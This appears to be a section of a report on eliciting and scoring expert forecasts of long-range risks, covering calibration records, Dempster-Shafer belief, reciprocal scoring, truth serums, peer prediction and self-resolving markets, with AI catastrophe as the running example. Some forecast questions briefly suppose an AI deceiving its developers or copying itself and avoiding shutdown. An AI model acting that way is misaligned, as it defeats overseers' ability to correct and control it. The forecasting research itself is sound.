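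Experts in energy technology have given poorly calibrated forecasts despite having decades of data. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checked forecasts of 2019 costs against the actual costs. Costs fell faster than the experts' intervals allowed, and simple models fitted to past costs did better than the elicited distributions. Both methods underestimated progress on almost every technology, probably because government policies and growing markets changed the whole sector in ways that past cost data did not reflect.

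Repeating an elicitation can reveal the same problem. In 2020, Wiser, Rand and colleagues (2021) asked specialists about the cost of wind power, five years after an earlier survey on the subject. Costs had fallen far more than the earlier experts predicted, and the new forecasts for 2050 were about half the old ones.

An organiser can't fix this by always assuming faster progress, because the XPT's forecasts for hydrogen and carbon capture were too optimistic. Wind turbines, unlike carbon capture, were already mass-produced, which may explain the difference, but that explanation is easier to see afterwards.

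The ice-sheet elicitations did use seed questions. In *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019) had 22 specialists answer 16 seed questions and weighted the specialists by Cooke's method. For 2100 under 5°C of warming, the combined distribution had a median of 51 cm of sea-level rise from melting ice sheets and a 95% quantile of 178 cm. The seed questions show which specialists judge known quantities in their field well, but nobody can check until 2100 whether weighting by those answers produced a good 95% quantile.

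The experts' uncertainty had grown since the United Nations climate panel's 2013 report, particularly about how ice flows and breaks up. A calibrated forecaster's range should narrow on average as evidence comes in, though it can sometimes widen. When a whole field's range widens, the most likely explanation is that its earlier estimates left something out.

AI forecasters are worse placed than either group. Turbines and glaciers in 2050 will obey the same physics as today's, while the AI systems that worry people most would be able to do things that no current system can. The experts who failed to foresee the effects of energy policy could at least have looked at how earlier policies worked. Seed questions about next year's benchmark scores do not test anyone's judgment of whether an AI system will learn to deceive its developers or governments will take over the leading companies. The practical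 remedy is for experts to reserve some probability for possibilities missing from their list and say how much. This widens their distributions, but there is no record to show how much widening is enough.

### AI systems as forecasters

Language models could provide a much better test of whether calibration carries over, because they can answer thousands of questions in an afternoon. They already forecast ordinary questions well. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) found that, on 464 Metaculus questions, the best models had better Brier scores than the human crowd but significantly worse scores than a group of expert forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters still beat every individual AI system in Metaculus's running contest in May 2026, but the systems were improving steadily and may have caught up since.

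Most claims of parity rest on backtests, in which the system forecasts questions whose answers are already known. Its training data may contain those answers or strong hints of them. According to the same analysis, testers have not reliably reproduced such results on large sets of questions that were still open.

A fair experiment would ask one system many open questions on different subjects, with deadlines from a week to several years, then check whether its calibration on the short-term questions predicted its calibration on the longer-term ones. It could also compare subjects on which the system has a lot of information with subjects on which it has little. No human panel could answer enough questions for this. But nobody has yet tested these systems on very long-range forecasts, or on conditional ones, such as the risk if governments slow AI down.

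A specialist who did well on seed questions in 2026 is the same person in 2030, but companies replace their AI models every few months. By the time a model's five-year forecasts resolve, nobody will be using it, and its successor will have no long-range record. The assumption that skill lasts would then have to hold across a family of models rather than for a single forecaster.

### Whether to ask for a probability at all

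Some critics go further and argue that asking for a single probability is a mistake when experts know so little. Lohn, a senior fellow at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, illustrates this with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Going by those sides, the chance of rolling a star might be 1/3. But you can be sure of only one star, and up to four sides could have one, so the chance could be anywhere from 1/6 to 4/6.

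Lohn calls the second figure Belief and the third Plausibility, terms from Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer's mathematical theory of evidence. The gap between them is ignorance, which falls to zero once you have seen every side of the die. An expert would give three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. For the die, these numbers are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. The probability is the first number divided by the sum of the first two.

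Giving separate numbers for Belief, for the evidence against and for what is unknown can change what a disagreement is about. Lohn shows that the sceptics at 0.1% and the concerned group at 25% could, mathematically, have the same Belief in catastrophe. The sceptics' three numbers might be 0.0005, 0.4995 and 0.5, and the concerned group's 0.0005, 0.0015 and 0.998. Both groups would then see almost no positive evidence that AI will destroy humanity, but they would differ over how strong the evidence against it is and how much they don't know. A policymaker who heard only "0.1%" and "25%" would miss that. Lohn doesn't claim that these groups actually thought this way, and their written arguments suggest that they also differed in Belief.

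The scheme's weakness is that it makes experts' judgments even harder to combine. Lohn combines the judgments of two experts who are 15% and 20% confident in a catastrophe, under different assumptions about what the remaining 85% and 80% mean.

| What the rest means | Rule for combining | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either rule | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager's, which counts conflict between experts as ignorance | 0.03 | 0.32 |
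| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster's, which removes the conflict and rescales | 0.04 | 0.04 |

An organiser could use the same two answers to support almost any conclusion. Lohn admits that this variety is an important shortcoming and that no rule is always right. Asking the experts directly how much they don't know would remove the first source of variation, but the organiser would still have to choose a rule. These rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence. For experts who have read the same articles, Lohn recommends a version of logarithmic pooling, which brings back that method's problems with overconfident experts.

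A related proposal keeps probabilities but lets experts give a set of them instead of a single number. An expert with imprecise probabilities might say that the risk is somewhere between 1% and 20% and refuse to name a point inside that range. This reflects how little the evidence settles, but it is hard to score because a wide enough range, like Ann's thousand-year intervals, is never wrong.

The philosopher Adam Elga raised a different problem in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010). One bet loses $10 if an event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't. A second bet wins $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. Yet someone whose probability for the event ranges from 10% to 80% could reasonably turn down each bet when it is offered, because each has an expected loss somewhere in that range. Defenders of imprecise probabilities can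 answer with a rule for evaluating the bets together, but that rule has to settle some of the choices that a single probability would have settled.

People who have to decide reply, more practically, that any choice implies a judgment about the probability. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would certainly prevent a disaster that costs $100 billion. On expected cost, it is worth buying if the chance of the disaster is above 1%. A government that declines is acting as if the chance were lower, even if it says it doesn't know the chance. A government that plans for the top of a range from 0.1% to 25% is acting as if the chance were 25%. Stating the probability explicitly lets other people see it and argue with it.

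Lohn accepts much of this, and recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is for the event and how strong it is against it. This takes little effort and seems worth doing. A government could use the answers to see which experts might change their minds as evidence arrives. An expert who says 5% because the evidence against a catastrophe is strong should revise that estimate slowly, while one who says 5% out of near-total ignorance could reasonably move to 50% within a year.

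Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments plan around such changes by deciding beforehand which observations would make them reconsider, such as AI systems independently completing software projects that last several weeks, or AI automating more than half of AI research. They also want forecasters to say how the probabilities would change under different policies, because an official can't tell from a 20% chance of some event whether the government could lower it. Forecasts tied to choices in this way can be less precise. A safeguard that is worthwhile at any probability above 1% is worth adopting whether the right figure is 5% or 25%, and refining the estimate only helps when the experts' answers fall on both sides of that threshold.

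## Scoring judgments when no answer will arrive

A proper scoring rule rewards honest forecasts, but an organiser can't apply it until somebody observes the outcome, and nobody would be left to observe human extinction. Promising to pay experts later also gives them an incentive to put the risk of extinction at zero. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) gives the example of someone who estimates the chance that a firm will go bankrupt next quarter and collects payment from the firm afterwards. A bankrupt firm pays nobody, so the forecaster does best by putting the risk at zero.

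When no answer will arrive, organisers can score each forecast against other people's judgments, which gives an intersubjective score, or look for questions that resolve sooner and whose answers would change the long-run forecast. Both are second best to scoring against the real answer. Lehmann points out that a proper scoring rule still works if there is only a chance that the organiser will apply it. For example, an organiser could ask a panel about ten steps of a cyberattack, test one in a trial, and pay the experts for accuracy on that step, as long as they couldn't tell in advance which step would be tested.

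### Forecasting the other group's forecast

In reciprocal scoring, the organiser divides forecasters into two groups that cannot communicate and asks each person to predict the other group's median forecast. The prize shrinks as (*f* − *m*)² grows, where *f* is the person's prediction and *m* is the other group's actual median. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) argues that the best way to predict what a group of skilled, hard-working people will forecast is to work out the right answer.

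Scoring forecasters on how well they predict another group's forecasts encourages accuracy only if they expect that group to be skilled and hard-working. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting deaths from pandemics over the next century. They can answer 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize if all three answers match. Since they can win with any of these answers, all three might skip the modelling. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling, and that anyone who does it will get the same answer, they can win only by doing it too.

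A forecaster who knows something the others don't has a reason to hide it. Suppose Dana thinks the risk of some disaster is 10%, but expects the other group's median to be 4% because they haven't read a report she has read. Her best-scoring answer is 4%. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams make such private knowledge rare. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the report, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This reply is weak because one reader won't move the median without persuading many teammates.

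Forecasters may also care about the truth for its own sake. In the model that Karger and colleagues use, a person's best answer is an average of their own estimate, weighted by how much they care about being right, and the forecast they expect from others, weighted by the size of the prize. If Dana's own estimate is 10%, she expects others to say 4%, and she gives the prize three times as much weight as the truth, she will answer (10% + 3 × 4%)/4 = 5.5%. A larger prize makes people work harder, but also moves their answers towards what they expect others to say. These effects don't conflict when people expect others, on average, to agree with them, as the model assumes.

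### The randomised test

Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on questions that would soon have answers. They recruited participants online, and 1,284 remained after exclusions. Each participant gave five quantiles for each of ten values as of 30 June, such as the oil price, the temperature in New York and the number of new COVID-19 cases in India. The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group competed for $100 prizes based on accuracy, and another competed for the same prizes based on how close their forecasts were to those of a panel of superforecasters. The third group could win the prizes only by lottery.

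The table gives the median participant's error, measured in standard deviations from the average of the lottery group. Lower is better.

| Basis for the prizes | Best guesses | All five quantiles |
|---|---|---|
| Actual outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Closeness to superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |

For best guesses, reciprocal scoring did as well as ordinary scoring, and both clearly beat the lottery. For all five quantiles, ordinary scoring was significantly better. But the five-quantile comparison is a poor test of distributions. The researchers measured the squared distance between each quantile and the true value, so a forecaster who honestly gives a wide interval gets a worse expected score than one who repeats their best guess five times. The experiment therefore shows that reciprocal scoring can make people's best guesses more accurate, but not that it makes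 their intervals better calibrated.

Lehmann adds that the experiment didn't test the full method. Participants predicted the forecasts of superforecasters, whom they knew to be better than themselves and who were competing on actual outcomes, so they could reasonably treat those forecasts as a stand-in for the truth. Two groups of AI specialists predicting each other's forecasts would have no such stand-in.

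The second study came closer to that. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters predicted how many Americans would die of COVID-19, and how that number would change if the government immediately adopted any one of 13 policies or bundles of policies. Nobody can observe the deaths under a policy that the government never adopted, so the researchers paid each forecaster based on how close their forecasts were to the other team's median. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83.

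Their baseline forecasts could be checked against actual deaths, and they were too low. For 2020, the combined median was 280,000 deaths and the official count was just under 379,000, a modest miss because the count was near the 75% quantile. Someone who had correctly predicted 379,000 would probably have lost money for it. The miss for 2021 was large: the combined median was about 110,000, and the official count had already reached 317,000 by the end of September.

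The teams may still have ranked the policies well, since a forecaster can misjudge the size of an epidemic but correctly judge what would slow it. Later research supported their judgment that banning large gatherings did little, but found weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders, which they had ranked as the best single policy. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported their true beliefs. The other seven said their reports had sometimes differed from their true beliefs, by about 15% on average.

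### Rewarding answers that are surprisingly common

Under reciprocal scoring, someone with an unusual opinion does best by hiding it. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed a way to remove this bias towards consensus. Each person answers a multiple-choice question and also predicts how many others will choose each answer. The score for an answer is

ln(actual share of people who gave it / share that people predicted).

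Suppose a survey asks AI researchers whether the risk of an AI catastrophe exceeds 5%. On average they predict that 20% will say yes, but 30% do. Everyone who said yes scores ln(30/20) = 0.41, and everyone who said no scores ln(70/80) = −0.13. The minority answer scores higher because it was more common than the researchers predicted. A separate part of the score rewards accurate predictions of the share of people who give each answer.

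Scoring answers by how much more common they are than predicted encourages honesty, because your own opinion is evidence about how common that opinion is. Suppose all the researchers agree that the share who privately believe "yes" is either 20% or 60%, and that both are equally likely. By Bayes' rule, someone who believes "yes" should then think 60% more likely and expect a share of 50%, while someone who believes "no" should expect 33%. If half the researchers believe "yes", as the first person expects, the average prediction will be about 42%. That person therefore expects "yes" to be more common than predicted, and by the same reasoning someone who believes "no" expects "no" to be more common than predicted.

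The argument requires many respondents and a fixed list of answers. It also requires everyone to start from the same view of what the shares might be and to expect others to be honest. Lehmann notes that people in published datasets often start from very different views. This is a serious problem for AI risk, where the two camps start from different views on almost everything.

Most experiments on the method have a simpler flaw. The scoring is hard to explain, so researchers usually tell participants only that honest answers will earn the most. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and finds that it works. In one experiment, people said they would donate 77% of their earnings when the question was hypothetical, but donated 44% when it was real. A group told that honest answers would earn more said 47%. This shows that people exaggerate less when they think somebody can catch them,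 whether or not the formula actually rewards honesty.

An attempt to use the formula for long-range forecasts produced inconsistent scores. Experts predicted changes in energy prices by choosing among seven ranges. For the price of oil in Australia, forecasts of an 11% to 25% rise and of a rise of 51% or more both earned high scores, but a forecast of a 26% to 50% rise earned a negative one. No possible future oil price would make both the lower and the higher forecast better than the one between them. Scores based on surprise treat the answers as separate labels, so they don't account for 30% being close to 25%.

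### Peer prediction

In peer prediction, each expert gives only one answer. The organiser uses it to forecast the next expert's answer, and scores the forecast when that expert replies.

Suppose inspectors examine AI systems for a dangerous ability. Everyone agrees that 20% of systems have it, and that an inspector notices warning signs in 80% of dangerous systems and 10% of safe ones. An inspector who sees warning signs should think there is a 67% chance that the system is dangerous, and a 57% chance that a second inspector will also report a warning. An inspector who sees none should think there is a 14% chance that the second inspector will report one. The organiser turns each inspector's report into a forecast of 57% or 14% and compares it with the second inspector's report using the Brier score, where lower is better. An inspector who sees warning signs has an expected score of 0.25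 if they report them and 0.43 if they hide them.

This calculation works only if the organiser knows the 20%, 80% and 10% figures and all the inspectors agree with them. An organiser who knew that much about dangerous AI systems would have little need for the panel.

The inspectors can also cheat. If they all report "no warning" every time, the organiser's 14% forecast is compared with a certain "no", and each inspector scores 0.02, which is better than the 0.15 that honest inspectors average. So the best-paid strategy is to call every system safe. In an experiment that Lehmann describes, online workers who played a game of this kind many times quickly learnt to coordinate on false reports, and a group with fixed pay was more honest. The game made cheating unusually easy, and honest answers took no effort, so fixed pay had an advantage. Later designs make honesty the best-paid strategy, but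 most of them need each person to answer several similar questions.

Simpler bets on other people's answers have done better. In a trial of "peer betting", participants guessed which of two boxes the experimenters had chosen, and could do an unpaid chore to earn another clue. The researchers explained the payments fully and did not say that honesty would pay. Participants who bet on others' guesses did more chores than those with fixed pay, but fewer than those who bet on the true answer. The extra clues made their guesses more accurate.

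### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a prediction market that pays according to its own last forecast instead of the outcome. People arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast the market closes with a small fixed probability. Those who came well before the end earn money for improving on the previous forecast, and the last few get a flat fee. If someone moves the forecast from *p* to *q* and the final forecast is *r*, their payment is

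*r* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

Suppose you move the forecast from 10% to 20%. If the market ends at 30%, you earn 0.3 × ln 2 + 0.7 × ln(0.8/0.9) = 0.13. If it ends back at 10%, you lose 0.04. If everyone repeats the first forecast, nobody earns anything, so the inspectors' trick wouldn't work here.

Paying people simply for agreeing with the next person would not produce honest forecasts. Two people who both say 99% earn more under this type of score than two who both say 60%, so each has a reason to exaggerate to influence the next person's forecast. Srinivasan and colleagues remove this incentive by placing many people between a forecaster and the final forecast. Each of them brings new evidence, so an earlier exaggeration has little effect on the final forecast.

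The proof assumes that everyone starts from the same beliefs, reasons perfectly and expects others to be honest. It also assumes that each person's evidence is independent of the others' once the true answer is fixed. AI specialists who have read the same papers don't meet that condition. If the whole field has misread a result, the hundredth forecaster will repeat the mistake, and the market will pay the first ninety for making it.

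There is little evidence from real people. Lehmann describes an experiment in which participants estimated the share of black balls in an urn, and a self-resolving market was as accurate as an ordinary one. However, many participants failed a test of whether they understood the rules, so they may have treated the self-resolving market as an ordinary one. In another experiment, with 78 people, three kinds of self-resolving market did slightly worse than an ordinary one, and on yes-or-no questions they did no better than chance.

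### Whether closeness to the crowd is a sign of accuracy

Organisers can also use other people's forecasts to find good forecasters, without changing how they pay anyone. A proxy score is a Brier score with the crowd's combined forecast in place of the outcome. If the combined forecast is 30%, someone who forecasts 40% scores 2 × (0.4 − 0.3)² = 0.02 on Brier's original scale.

*Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) describes a study in which 175 people forecast 11 events in politics, economics and public health. The correlation between forecasters' proxy scores and their actual Brier scores was 0.66. The researchers then split the questions in every possible way into groups of five and six, and used the proxy scores on one group to predict accuracy on the other. The correlation fell to 0.44, which is still higher than the correlations for most measures of intelligence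 or expertise in the studies that Atanasov and Himmelstein reviewed.

In data from the Good Judgment Project, proxy scores on 30 questions identified which of two forecasters was more accurate on other questions about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores were somewhat better at identifying poor forecasters than the best ones, probably because careless answers are usually far from the crowd's, but excellent answers may be too.

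Proxy scores help most when few questions have resolved. Lehmann describes a method that uses ordinary scores for resolved questions and proxy scores for the rest. It predicted final rankings better than past accuracy alone did. But the proxy scores worked very well in one of the two tournaments and hardly at all in the other, and nobody has explained why.

Lehmann also cites a recent study of low-probability events, in which proxy scoring made people's judgments about as accurate as Brier scoring did. This is the most relevant result for catastrophes, though the study still had to use judgments that the researchers could check.

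### Errors that everyone shares

All these methods score people by comparing them with each other, so none of them can penalise an error that everyone makes. Suppose twenty panellists expect AI to score 40% on a benchmark and one expects 80%. If AI then scores 80%, the panellist who was exactly right will have the worst proxy score, and an organiser who used proxy scores as weights would have given that person the least weight.

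AI forecasters have made shared errors, since most of their large misses on benchmarks and revenue were in the same direction. The studies that link closeness to the crowd with accuracy used questions on which the crowd was mostly right. Prelec's score penalizes minority views less, but it rewards a view that is more popular than respondents predicted, whether or not it is true.

The score also depends on whom the organiser invites. An expert who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% looks incompetent in a group that puts it at 20%, and an expert who says 20% looks incompetent among sceptics. Organisers could ask each camp to predict the other's median, which would show who understands the other side's argument but not who is right. Karger and colleagues mention a related exercise in which forecasters predict what each of four schools of thought on China would say.

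### What LEAP's panellists were predicting

The Forecasting Research Institute used a similar idea in the LEAP question that its panel will settle by vote in 2030. The 23% it first reported as the chance of rapid progress was the share of panellists expected to choose "rapid" over "slow" or "moderate". The blog post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objected that a share of votes is not a probability. A forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

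To predict the share, a panellist has to combine the chance of rapid progress with how the panel would vote if it happens and if it doesn't. Three panellists could combine different estimates and all answer 23%.

| Chance of rapid progress | Share voting "rapid" if it happens | Share voting "rapid" if it doesn't | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Not needed | 23% | 23% |
| 10% | 77% | 17% | 23% |
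| 25% | 80% | 4% | 23% |

The published figure is consistent with any of them. The best answer also depends on the payment rule. The panellist in the last row thinks the share will be either 80% or 4%, and considers 4% three times as likely. The best answer is 23% if the penalty is based on squared error, but 4% if it is based on absolute error. Few people work this out in the middle of a long survey, and some panellists may have given their probability of rapid progress instead.

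One of the report's researchers, replying to the post in a personal capacity, defended the question. The researcher argued that a vote lets the institute reward accurate answers even though people will disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, and that a crowd's judgment is usually better than one person's. They cited reciprocal scoring as a precedent and agreed to explain the method more clearly in the report.

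The defence is a good reason to ask the question but not to report the answer as a probability. The institute could ask each panellist for both a direct probability and a predicted share, though only the share can be scored. The gap between them would show how much the panellist trusts the panel's future verdict.

The post also argued that even the "slow" scenario was ambitious, because it had AI doing about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and panellists who expected less had no lower option. The researcher replied that "best matching" covers such cases and that other LEAP questions allow a wider range of outcomes. Some people had complained that AI had already reached the slow scenario.

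LEAP's 2026 question about artificial general intelligence also depends on the panel, but specifically on whether a majority agrees. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, panellists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists. The system would have to outperform a top-10% professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human's cost.

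This wording removes the confusion between shares and probabilities. If the question about rapid progress had asked for the chance of a majority, the three panellists in the table would have given their actual beliefs of 0%, 10% and 25%. Their answers would still be forecasts of a vote. That vote will depend on impressions, because nobody will test an AI system against professionals in every occupation. The panel may also have different members by 2050.

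The median expert gave an 80% chance of such a majority. Experts also said when they would expect it if it happens at all, and the median answers were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The often-quoted 2050 therefore assumes that general intelligence arrives at some point. The overall chance reaches 50% only when this conditional chance reaches 62.5%, since 80% × 62.5% = 50%. A straight line between the 2050 and 2065 answers reaches 62.5% in about 2057.

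### Linking a distant question to a near one

The other substitute for a missing answer is a question that resolves sooner. Lehmann describes choice-matching, a method that pays people based on such a question. The organiser asks forecasters what share of the world's energy will come from nuclear fusion in 2100, and whether a company will reach a certain fusion milestone by 2030. Forecasters earn money for their own accuracy on the milestone and for the average accuracy on it of everyone who gave the same answer about 2100. A sceptic who pretended to be an enthusiast about 2100 would be paid partly for the enthusiasts' accuracy on the milestone, which the sceptic expects to be poor.

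This works only if everyone links the two questions in the same way. A study in Warsaw paired a question about how much people would pay for solar panels with one about how much they would spend on planting trees. Only 54% of participants in a survey thought the two went together, and 25% thought the opposite.

An organiser can also ask directly how strong the link is. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) proposes scoring forecasters on how well they predict others' judgments of things that nobody can check, including how informative a question is. A question is informative if its answer would change people's minds, and one can calculate this.

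Suppose an expert puts the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10%. The expert also sees a 25% chance that evaluators will find by 2030 that an AI system can copy itself and avoid being shut down, and says that this finding would raise the risk to 25% and its absence would lower it to 5%. These answers are coherent because 0.25 × 25% + 0.75 × 5% = 10%. If the average didn't come to 10%, the expert would have to revise at least one answer.

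The expected change in belief is the size of each move multiplied by its probability:

0.25 × 15 points + 0.75 × 5 points = 7.5 points.

Dramatic questions often do worse on this measure. Suppose another event would raise the expert's estimate from 10% to 80% but has only a 1% chance of happening. Its absence would lower the estimate to about 9.3%, so the expected change is only 1.4 points. Squaring the changes before averaging them gives the expected improvement in the expert's Brier score. This gives more weight to rare but large shifts, so the two questions are much closer, at 0.0075 for the first and 0.005 for the second.

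### Twenty-two people who disagreed about AI

In a 2023 study published in 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, some worried about AI and some sceptical. The median worried participant put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 20%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%. They worked together to find questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds the most.

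Neither camp moved far towards the other during the study. One of the best questions they found, about whether evaluators would conclude that AI can replicate itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown, was expected to narrow the 20-percentage-point gap between them by only about one point.

An example with invented numbers shows why even a good question may do so little.

| | Worried participant | Sceptic |
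|---|---|---|
| Risk now | 20% | 0.12% |
| Chance that the answer is yes | 25% | 5% |
| Risk if yes | 29% | 1% |
| Risk if no | 17% | 0.07% |

A yes would widen the gap from 20 points to 28, because the worried participant would become more worried while the sceptic's estimate barely changed. A no would narrow it to 17. On average, the gap should shrink by 0.2 points according to the worried participant's probabilities and by 2.4 according to the sceptic's. Each expects almost all of the average change to come from the other's estimate, because a coherent forecaster can't expect their own estimate to rise or fall on average.

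The two camps were much closer on a broader question about the next thousand years. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause human extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being in that period, and the median worried participant gave 40%. Part of the disagreement about 2100 is therefore about timing, and questions that resolve by 2030 may do more to settle that part.

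When the answers arrive in 2030, the institute can also ask participants for new estimates and check whether they changed as predicted. For example, if a sceptic said that a yes would raise their estimate tenfold and the answer is yes, their new estimate should be about ten times higher. If people don't change their estimates as they said they would, their other conditional forecasts deserve less trust, including those about risks that nobody will ever be able to check.
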